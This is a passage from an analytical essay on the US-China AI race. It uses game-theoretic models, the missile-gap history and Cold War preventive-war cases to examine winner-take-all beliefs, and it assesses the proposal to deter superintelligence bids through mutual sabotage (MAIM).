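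The more second place is worth, the less sure a country needs to be that its rival isn't cheating before it restrains itself. Call the gain from accelerating *G*. Compared with racing, restraint leaves a country better off by *c* − *G* if its rival also holds back, and worse off by *G* if the rival races. The country should therefore hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is greater than *G*/*c*. If *c* is 40, that threshold is 50 per cent when second place is worth nothing, but only 5 per cent when second place is worth 90.

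Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again each round, with some chance that AGI arrives in that round and some income if it doesn't. Suppose accelerating earns 1 more per round, because better models bring in customers, and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round. If *G* is 20, the shared cost must now be more than 29 to make restraint stable. Commercial profit is therefore a separate reason to race, and a better second place would not remove it. If countries can detect cheating and respond to it, the threat of renewed racing can support restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation.

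In some models, the value of second place has no effect on whether mutual restraint is stable. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers an agreement not to build superintelligence at all. If both sides keep it, nobody loses the race, so the loser's payoff is not part of the calculation. A side that breaks the agreement wins a victory worth *W* if its AI is safe and suffers a disaster that costs it *D* if it is not. Breaking the agreement has a negative expected payoff once the chance of disaster exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), which is 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good. In the RAND model, restraint means building AGI more carefully, so someone still comes second and the value of second place matters. Even under a ban, that value affects how much a side risks by complying while its rival secretly builds.

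*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) likewise calls the race a trust dilemma, even though it assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. It argues that a state concerned with survival would also have to consider that a race makes great-power war and loss of control over the AI more likely.

The competitors in these examples are equals, but in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which one state is ahead. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, and find that states have the strongest incentive to race when they are nearly level. When the gap is larger, the leader may prefer to pause while the follower keeps racing, because cutting corners is the follower's only chance of winning. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 (winner-take-all) to 0.7, a catastrophe doesn't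 have to be as harmful for a joint pause to be stable. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the 15 per cent is a rough reading of expert surveys. But the follower's behaviour also fits the experiment, and it suggests that improving second place matters most for the side that expects to lose.

### What the models can show about governments

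Tan's algebra proves that a shared disaster will not deter two equally safe competitors if each is certain that the other will go ahead. The conclusion depends on those assumptions, and the algebra cannot establish that the United States and China meet them. Nobody can measure *S*, *D* or *p* for a technology that doesn't exist yet, so the 12.5 and the 62.5 are only illustrations. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because competitors in models with quite different rules accept less danger when the loser keeps more.

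Tan notes that the race accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction, and considers this consistent with his result. It is consistent, but mutual racing is also a stable outcome in the RAND model, and leaders who thought the warnings exaggerated would have raced in any of the models. The acceleration is therefore weak evidence about which model is right.

The models also treat each state as a single player that knows its own interests. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that countries may judge the risks differently, hold private information or face more than two competitors. A president might care more about the next election than about a share of the winnings in ten years, and companies make many of the decisions that the models assign to governments. In these models, no state can steal the leading state's AI or attack its data centres, so a follower can only choose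 how fast to build. Leaders also act on the value they expect second place to have, which may be far from its real value.

The models' predictions differ most clearly about what happens when one side slows down first. If a government or company visibly stopped some dangerous work, and its rival knew about the pause and shared the concern but continued at full speed, that would support Tan's assumption. If the rival slowed down too, that would support the view that the main obstacles are detection and trust.

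## How belief in a winner-take-all race forms and spreads

A government that is sure its rival will race has little reason to hold back. It can become sure without good evidence, because its own precautions may lead the rival to act as if it were racing.

Suppose American leaders decide that losing an AI race would be fatal. They spend more, block chip sales to China and keep their best models secret. Chinese leaders cannot tell whether these steps are defensive or a bid for dominance, so they take similar steps. The Americans then take China's secrecy as proof that they were right. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which measures one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe.

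| Step in the loop | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|
| A government concludes that losing would be fatal | A realistic estimate of what the loser would keep |
| It speeds up and grows secretive | Limits on its most dangerous work that the rival can see |
| The rival takes this for a bid for dominance | Talks or inspections that reveal the purpose of the work |
| The rival does the same, which seems to confirm the first government's fear | Asking whether a merely frightened rival would have acted the same way |

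A calculation with invented numbers shows why the last row matters. American officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that China is racing for superintelligence. They then learn that China has moved its best researchers into a secret programme. A China that was racing would do this 90 per cent of the time, and one that was only frightened would do it 60 per cent of the time. The chance that China is racing therefore rises to

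(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 39%

If the officials forget that their own policy frightens China, they might assume that China would do this only 20 per cent of the time if it were not racing. They would then put the chance that China is racing at 66 per cent after the same news.

This mistake can start a race. In RAND's prisoner's dilemma model, using the earlier numbers and assuming the loser gets nothing, a country should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 50 per cent chance that its rival will too. The careful officials put that chance at 61 per cent and hold back, while the careless ones put it at 34 per cent and race. If second place is worth 90 per cent of first, the threshold falls to 5 per cent, and both groups hold back.

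### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States, a supposed shortfall that became known as the missile gap. The table shows how American intelligence agencies' estimates changed.

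| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 already in place |
| September 1961 | 10–25 already in place |
| Real number in 1961, as historians now believe | about 4 |

Public forecasts were even higher. In 1958 the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that by 1961 the Soviet Union would have 1,000 of these missiles and the United States 70.

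The early estimates rested largely on what Soviet factories could build. The first Soviet missile was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, so Soviet leaders waited for a better one, while Khrushchev boasted that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. American U-2 spy planes had found few launch sites but had covered only part of the country. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, but he could not explain why in public without revealing the flights. The first successful Corona spy satellite returned its film in August 1960, and another year of pictures brought the estimate down to 10–25.

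Several groups gained from the error. Kennedy and other Democrats could accuse Eisenhower of neglecting the country's defences. The error also strengthened the case for buying missiles, which helped the companies that made them and the Air Force, whose estimates were usually the highest. Khrushchev had more influence than his few missiles justified.

McNamara told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap. The next month Kennedy still asked Congress for ten more Polaris submarines and for the capacity to build Minuteman missiles twice as fast. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris missiles. Better evidence corrected the estimate of Soviet missiles but did not stop the American build-up. The supposed gap was not the only reason for the build-up, since McNamara also had to satisfy Congress.

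Proof that one country is ahead can reassure that country but also frighten its rival, as the correction did. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was well ahead. Khrushchev now knew that his bluff had failed, and a year later he was installing missiles in Cuba.

Chris Brose, a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, has argued that a lost AI lead, unlike a missile gap, could not be recovered. History supports his point about missiles, since the real gap favoured the United States and the Soviet Union closed it within about a decade. His point about AI depends on whether leads compound, and the lags measured so far do not show that they do. If Brose is right, though, a government cannot safely wait four years for better evidence, which is how long it took to disprove the supposed Soviet lead in missiles.

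### What American leaders have said about AI

The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. At an event that month called "Winning the AI Race", Trump said that America had started the race and would win it, Axios reported. A year later, he told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", according to *Trump says US must win AI race* in The Morung Express. By September 2026 his wording was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes from a New York Times report.

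Bessent had made similar remarks before he said that nothing else would matter if China pulled away. In June 2026 he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article on a Republican senator's website. In an earlier post on X, he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

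These leaders mostly think the United States is ahead, whereas believers in the missile gap thought it was falling behind. In January 2026 Trump said "We're leading China by a lot". Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, rated this half true, because experts put the lead in models at a few months but considered the American advantage in chips commanding. A leader who exaggerates a lead may feel less fear, but also has more to lose if the public later learns that the lead was small.

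Officials also disagree about what winning means. According to Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, some officials under President Biden came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give the first country to have it lasting dominance. Several of Trump's advisers reject the idea that AGI is close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called it "a distraction". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, said that winning meant the world would run on American technology instead of Chinese. A country could lose that contest for markets without suffering the ruin that Bessent fears.

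American policy on chips fits Sacks's definition better than Bessent's. The government has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes this as a sign that Washington has not consistently raced. Sacks argues that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. But a government that expected a Chinese lead to be fatal would probably not risk selling China the chips.

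*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), gives the clearest military version of the winner-take-all belief. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The war shows how much a modest technological lead can achieve in a conventional conflict, but it is a poor guide to what a lead would achieve against China, which has nuclear weapons, as Iraq did not.

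### Is China racing for superintelligence?

China's main AI policy, AI Plus, is a plan for adoption. The State Council, China's cabinet, published it in August 2025, with targets of more than 70 per cent use of intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Transformer notes that the plan mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. China's economic planning agency has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says China will "explore development paths" for general AI, but this commitment is weak compared with the adoption targets.

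Chinese leaders also praise openness. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called for open-source development, cooperation and sharing at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Speeches are weak evidence, but Chinese companies have given away many of their best models. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide everything would have reason to stop them from doing so. However, openness also makes sense for a country that is behind, and China could end it after catching up.

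Spending points the same way. By early 2026 the four largest American cloud companies had announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Transformer reports that Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. This evidence is harder to interpret, though, because China may be spending less by choice or because it lacks money and chips.

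China's response to the H200 is better evidence, because China could have had more of these chips and chose not to. Brookings reports that after Washington relaxed its controls, Beijing limited imports to favour Chinese chipmakers. A government desperate to reach superintelligence within two or three years would probably have bought all the chips it could, but one preparing for a contest of 10 or 20 years might have limited imports to avoid depending on a rival. The limits are therefore stronger evidence against a short race than against a long one.

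Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions than the state. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long described AGI as his goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in September 2025 of going beyond AGI to superintelligence. His company had already promised to invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in AI and cloud computing over three years. But prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner working in China, thinks true AGI must be able to act in the physical world, and Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, agrees.

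Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Transformer that the Chinese Communist Party judges AI by what it can do for the party's economic, political and social goals in five years' time. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state AGI programme would need. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still found that China was not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

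### "The most dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has criticised the idea of an AI race for years. In a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, he and the philosopher Stephen Cave separated the danger of talking about a race from the dangers of an actual race and of somebody winning it. Such talk could make cooperation harder and discourage caution even if nobody had begun to race.

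His later chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, makes the stronger claim that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify racing. They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent.

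In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, including Transformer's editor, published *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of how technology companies have used the race. Transformer's article, by one of the co-authors, describes much of the same evidence:

- In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and asked for billions of dollars in government funding. One official later concluded that the claim was only a sales pitch.
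- Scale AI and Palantir, which sell AI to the military, warned about China while they sought government work. Scale AI won a deal worth $249 million in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.
- A website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".
- OpenAI's advice to the government on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to loosen copyright rules.

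Other researchers have noticed the same pattern. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the merging of economic and security goals a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them government support. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, identifies a common theme of "AI nationalism", its term for the belief that American AI companies advance the country's values and interests. One executive warned senators at a hearing against copying Chinese regulation.

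This evidence shows that companies found the race useful, but the race could still be real, since a company can profit from a true warning. Anthropic used the danger from China to argue for tighter controls on chips, while Nvidia said that America would win by selling chips to the world. The fact that both invoked China is therefore little help in judging which policy would be right.

Many of the sceptical accounts come from the same few people. Ó hÉigeartaigh contributed to the chapter, the study and the Wire China article, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* relies heavily on him. Sheehan and Brookings are more independent, and they agree with him about China's emphasis on adoption. The Transformer article names the publication's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), among the groups that shaped Biden's policy, so on that point at least it was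 not written to please the funder.

### Could Chinese ambitions be hidden?

People who take the race seriously can point to older official plans, such as China's national plan of 2017, which set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In the slides for *AGI*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) himself quoted the plan's aim of building "China's first-mover advantage" in AI. Being first in AI is not the same as being first to superintelligence, but the plan shows that Chinese leaders wanted to do more than use other people's technology.

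Secrecy is a harder problem for the sceptics. In 1943 nobody could have learned from Roosevelt's speeches that the United States was building an atomic bomb. If Chinese leaders had decided to race for superintelligence, they would have good reason to talk about factories and hospitals instead. A government can also change its mind. Aschenbrenner predicted that the Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI, so evidence that it has not yet done so does not refute him. *Trump sees the China threat* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that China already understands what is at stake and is investing heavily.

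A secret programme to train the largest models would still leave traces, because it would need huge data centres, which satellites can photograph, and many chips, which have to be made or smuggled. Because China is short of advanced chips, a secret programme there would have to take them from companies already using them, and those companies' products would suffer. A programme that relied mainly on better algorithms would be much harder to spot. The absence of visible signs is therefore good evidence against a large secret programme in China, but weaker evidence against a small one.

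Arguments that infer a race from secrecy also need a limit. If American officials treat both open and closed Chinese models as proof that China is racing, their belief no longer depends on evidence. They could avoid this by deciding in advance what they would expect to see if China were not racing.

### Does calling it a race change what people do?

The closest experiments study cooperation in general. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had American students play a prisoner's dilemma for several rounds. Some were told it was the Wall Street Game and others the Community Game, but the rules and payments were identical. About a third of the students cooperated in the Wall Street Game, compared with about two-thirds in the Community Game. Dormitory staff had chosen the students they thought most and least likely to cooperate, but their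 choices predicted almost nothing about who did.

Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson and colleagues later tested why the game's name mattered, in *Social Framing Effects* (2012). Players again cooperated more in a Community Game than in a Stock Market Game when both chose at once. The difference disappeared when the second player could see what the first had done. The name had apparently changed what players expected of each other rather than what they wanted. If governments respond similarly, talk of a race does most harm when neither side can see what the other is doing.

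*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, is closer to the subject but less rigorous. It draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants play governments and AI companies. The people who ran the sessions saw races destabilise the simulated world and concluded that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. But they relied on their own observations and did not compare groups that heard about a race with groups that did not. Neither the students nor the players faced the advisers, voters and companies that influence a president.

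### False, self-fulfilling or sincere

Critics of the AI race sometimes claim at the same time that the belief in a winner-take-all race is false, that it is making itself true, and that its promoters do not really hold it. Each claim needs different evidence.

Belief in a winner-take-all race can mean believing that China is racing for superintelligence or that whoever gets there first will take everything. On the public evidence, China is probably not racing for superintelligence at present. Whether the first to reach it would take everything is still an open question, and the answer doesn't depend on China's intentions. If one superintelligence could disarm every rival, a country that reached it by accident while pursuing economic growth would be just as dangerous. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) criticises the view that whoever reaches something like AGI wins,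 and warns that it increases the risk of conflict, possibly over Taiwan, but a view can have that effect and still be true.

The argument that the belief is self-fulfilling relies mainly on examples from trade and chips. American export controls appear to have pushed China towards making its own chips, according to research cited in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage. SETA's *America's AI dominance race* cites the steep American tariffs of May 2024, after which China's commerce ministry promised to defend the country's interests. American progress may also speed China up more directly, because rivals quickly copy AI advances, as Lawfare points out.

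China had made building its own chip industry a national goal by 2015, however, so the 2022 controls probably hurried an existing policy. The critics' evidence also counts against the strongest version of their claim. If nearly four years of export controls and talk of a race have not led China to centralise its computing power or make AGI a priority, the belief has not yet produced the race it describes, though it may have made restraint harder to defend. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out and heard a Chinese participant at a meeting say that the plan's first line made things very difficult for people in China who wanted safety rules. That is one person's account, but it describes how the loop would begin on the Chinese side.

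Outsiders can't easily judge whether advocates of the race are sincere. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essays, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. He may have exaggerated to attract investors, or he may have believed his forecast enough to bet on it. Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* likewise says that some believe their own claims while others may be inflating the threat.

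An official who sincerely believes in the race might change course after seeing that China had built no giant secret data centres, but a company that uses China to argue against regulation would have no reason to mention it. Eisenhower's silence about the U-2 flights left the public debate to people who gained from belief in the missile gap. A government that withheld reassuring intelligence about China would repeat his mistake.

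## When fear of falling behind makes a preventive attack attractive

A government that thinks it is losing a race for superintelligence can speed up, but it can also attack the leader's programme before the leader finishes. The more the government expects to lose by coming second, the more tempting this preventive attack becomes.

### Why a promise of restraint may not help

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence thirty years later, asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why reasonable governments sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A rising state can promise to be moderate later, but once it is strong it has no reason to keep the promise, and its rival knows this. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem*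 (2006) that this leads to war when the shift in power is large and fast relative to what the two sides would lose by fighting.

Suppose two states divide something worth 100 a year, for two years. Each state would lose 20 in a war, and the winner would get everything from then on. The declining state would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but only 10 per cent next year.

| Outcome | Declining state gets | Rising state gets |
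|---|---|---|
| War this year | 120 | 40 |
| Rising state gives up everything this year and nothing next year | 100 | 100 |
| Rising state gives up everything this year and 30 next year | 130 | 70 |

Both states prefer the outcome in the last row to war. But next year the declining state would expect to lose more than it gained from a war, so the rising state could safely give it nothing. The declining state foresees this and attacks now. If its chance of winning fell only to 50 per cent, it could still expect to gain 30 by fighting next year. The rising state would then have to offer it 30, and the two could avoid war.

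Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, apply this reasoning to AI. They think preventive war is particularly plausible if a state close to AGI cannot credibly commit to not dominating its adversaries. A sudden intelligence explosion would be the kind of large, fast shift that Powell described, unlike a lead that stayed at four months and gave its holder only slightly better weapons.

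### When an attack pays

Let *p* be the chance, in a government's view, that its rival will succeed if nobody interferes. Let *L* be the loss the government would suffer from that success, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent it, and *C* the cost of attacking. On average the attack pays when

*p* × *L* × *s* > *C*

The table gives the lowest *p* at which an attack is worthwhile if it has a 50 per cent chance of working. The numbers are invented, on a scale where the government's present position is worth 100.

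| Value of second place | Loss (*L*) | Belief needed if attacking costs 30 | Belief needed if attacking costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 63% | 21% |
| 30 | 70 | 86% | 29% |
| 60 | 40 | never pays | 50% |
| 95 | 5 | never pays | never pays |

When coming second means a loss of 5, an attack can save at most 2.5 on average, so a government should not attack even if it is certain its rival will succeed. When the loss is 95, the government should be fairly sure of the danger before attacking if the attack would itself bring large losses, but a suspicion is enough if those losses would be small.

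Most of the expected loss from attacking comes from how the victim might respond. If a nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000, a 1 per cent chance of starting one adds an expected loss of 10, and a 3 per cent chance adds 30. At 5 per cent the expected loss is 50, which is more than the attack could ever save. A nuclear force that can survive an attack may therefore protect its owner's data centres as well as its cities, but only if the attacker believes that hitting a data centre could lead to nuclear war. A hidden cyberattack may seem to carry much less of that risk than a missile, so it is more tempting.

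The value of *s* depends on whether the attack changes the final outcome, which is harder than hitting the target. Suppose an attack has a 90 per cent chance of wrecking the rival's data centres, but the rival would rebuild them and still succeed two times out of three. *s* is then only 30 per cent, and at a cost of 30 the attack is never worthwhile, even if second place is worth only 5. An attack could also convince the rival that it needs superintelligence to protect itself.

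### Three nuclear cases

The United States had the only atomic bombs in the world from 1945 to 1949, and some Americans wanted to preserve this monopoly by force. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, argued soon after the war that the United States should destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. In Britain the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

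When the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it had too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, with nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. The Soviet army could also have occupied much of western Europe in response to an attack. American officials overestimated how long this monopoly would last. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the first Soviet bomb would most probably be ready in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

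The first Soviet atomic test made the argument for preventive war more urgent. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The Truman administration disowned the speech. A few days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week. A secret review of American strategy, NSC-68, had already rejected preventive war that April. It concluded that atomic attacks alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether duty to future generations required starting a war at the best moment, but his administration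 formally ruled out preventive war the following year.

A decade later the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme, as William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000–01). In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out Khrushchev about stopping the programme together, but Khrushchev was not interested. American officials studied air strikes and covert sabotage. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against both. He thought that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the balance of power, that an attack would only delay the bomb, and that American intelligence might not know where all the sites were.

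In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They added that if the two countries went to war for some other reason, they would seriously consider striking China's nuclear sites. China tested its bomb a month later. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium. An attack on the plant they suspected of making plutonium would therefore not have stopped the test.

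In 1969, after Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border, the Soviet Union hinted that it might attack China's nuclear facilities. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react. China's few nuclear weapons and enormous army made an attack risky, because the Soviet Union might have been drawn into a war it could not end. Chinese leaders took the threats seriously enough to leave Beijing in October, and the two countries opened border talks the same month. Michael Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010) credits the Soviet threats with getting China to negotiate. If that was their main purpose, 1969 was partly a case of coercion and is weaker evidence about preventive war.

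All three potential attackers stood to lose a lot by attacking and might not have succeeded. In 1964 the United States also expected to lose little by letting China build the bomb, because it had tens of thousands of warheads and could deter a China with a handful. American leaders had a stronger motive to attack in the late 1940s, when they could not know whether they could coexist with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union.

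The danger was greatest before the rising state had a force that could survive an attack. American leaders stopped treating preventive war as a serious option once the Soviet Union could retaliate against American cities. But a first nuclear test did not make a state safe immediately, since the Soviet Union threatened China five years after the first Chinese test.

Governments have been less restrained than these cases suggest. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. None of those three countries had nuclear weapons, so the attackers ran a much smaller risk.

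The United States and China can already retaliate with nuclear weapons, long before either has superintelligence. In this respect, attacking either country's AI programme would be more dangerous than an American attack on the Soviet Union would have been in 1946. A larger *L* could outweigh the extra danger. A rival with superintelligence might be able to conquer the United States, which a rival with a few atomic bombs, though frightening, could not do.

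### The proposal to deter AI dominance with sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose to make this temptation to attack a source of stability. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each major power makes clear that it will sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence. If every power expects this, none has much to gain from such a bid. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the same proposal, asks how Washington might respond if Beijing were on the verge of an insurmountable lead, so the logic does not depend on who is ahead.

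In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They argue that large AI projects are now easy to disrupt because the data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, the companies' security is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. They want states to preserve this vulnerability by not protecting their projects too heavily. They also want states to agree on escalating responses, starting with mild interference, and eventually to let each other inspect their data centres.

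The name invites comparison with mutual assured destruction. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective. They judge that AI sabotage clearly lacks four of them: an obvious red line, a visible attack, a known attacker, and a shared understanding of the rules. They consider the other three doubtful, including the conditions that retaliation succeeds and that the weapons stay under their owners' control.

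Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong test, because nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while MAIM stops a project before it is complete. Sabotage can do that even if the victim never learns who did it. They are right about attribution, but the difference also weakens the proposal. A nuclear threat works best when nobody has to carry it out, whereas a state that relies on sabotage has to judge correctly when to use it.

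### Seeing the danger in time

Wildeford and Delaney warn that a state might conceal its data centres or spread the work over many sites. Even if rivals could see the work, they might not be able to tell how dangerous the resulting AI was. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* says that rivals could make two mistakes, missing a breakthrough or sabotaging ordinary work.

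Suppose 1 in 20 large AI projects is a genuine bid for dominance, and a rival's spies recognise such a bid 90 per cent of the time but also raise a false alarm about 10 per cent of ordinary projects. Then 32 per cent of their alarms are correct. If second place is worth 5 and every genuine bid would succeed, an alarm does not justify an attack that lowers the attacker's payoff by 30, because that would require 63 per cent confidence that the bid is genuine. It does justify an attack that lowers the payoff by 10. A state that could sabotage projects at this smaller loss would therefore attack on every alarm, and about two-thirds of its targets would be harmless.

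Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND raised the related danger of premature attacks in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections they propose would reduce the problem. Their first point is only half convincing. Governments would make mistakes anyway, but a declared policy of sabotage makes them more likely to act on those mistakes.

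An agreed red line would help if governments could recognise when a rival had crossed it. AI development has no single event like the launch of a missile, so a state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seemed worth a confrontation. In *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis argues that the proposed red lines are unclear and that rivals could not monitor them. He also thinks a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. A government that needed a month to detect the recursion, confirm it and agree on a response would then be too late.

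Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion taking months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if it turned out to be faster. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact limits. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair point about vague threats, but it also counts against sabotage, because if the threat of nuclear retaliation deters cyberattacks on the American power grid, it might also deter one on an American AI project.

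### Whether sabotage would last, and whether the threat would deter

After an attack, a state still knows its algorithms and can rebuild its data centre or move the work elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney therefore doubt that sabotage would stop a determined rival for long. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would delay destabilising projects for some years, until states can verify each other's restraint. They also point out that a state which moved or fortified its data centres would have less to spend on research.

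A delay could also reverse the roles. If the follower is four months behind and its attack costs the leader six months, the follower is now two months ahead, and the former leader has the same reason to attack. The two could take turns attacking until they preferred an agreement, as Hendrycks and colleagues hope, or until one responded with something worse than sabotage. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that stealing the leader's model is also a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap. Theft has the advantage of leaving the leader's project intact, but it puts a dangerous model in more hands.

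Probably the most serious objection comes from Rehman and colleagues, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that obeys the threat of sabotage loses its AI project, which is also the worst that can happen if it defies the threat. If the project is worth 100 and sabotage works half the time, defiance is worth 50 on average and obedience is worth nothing, so the state carries on.

The objection is weaker if the threat covers only the most dangerous work. Suppose ordinary AI products account for 60 of the project's value of 100, and a recursion accounts for the other 40. A state that gives up the recursion keeps 60. A state that persists has an even chance of keeping or losing everything, which is worth 50 on average, so it should comply. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that tying the threat to recursion would push a rival towards safer methods. For MAIM to work this way, sabotage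 would have to be precise enough to spare a compliant rival's ordinary AI industry, and the rival would have to believe that it was. Even that would not be enough if the recursion were worth much more than everything else combined.

### Whether the saboteur could itself be deterred

People regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Wildeford and Delaney argue that for MAIM to work, governments would have to start treating some training as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to happen as officials grasp what superintelligence could do, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The change would have to come first, because a government that sabotaged a project before others saw it as threatening would look like the aggressor.

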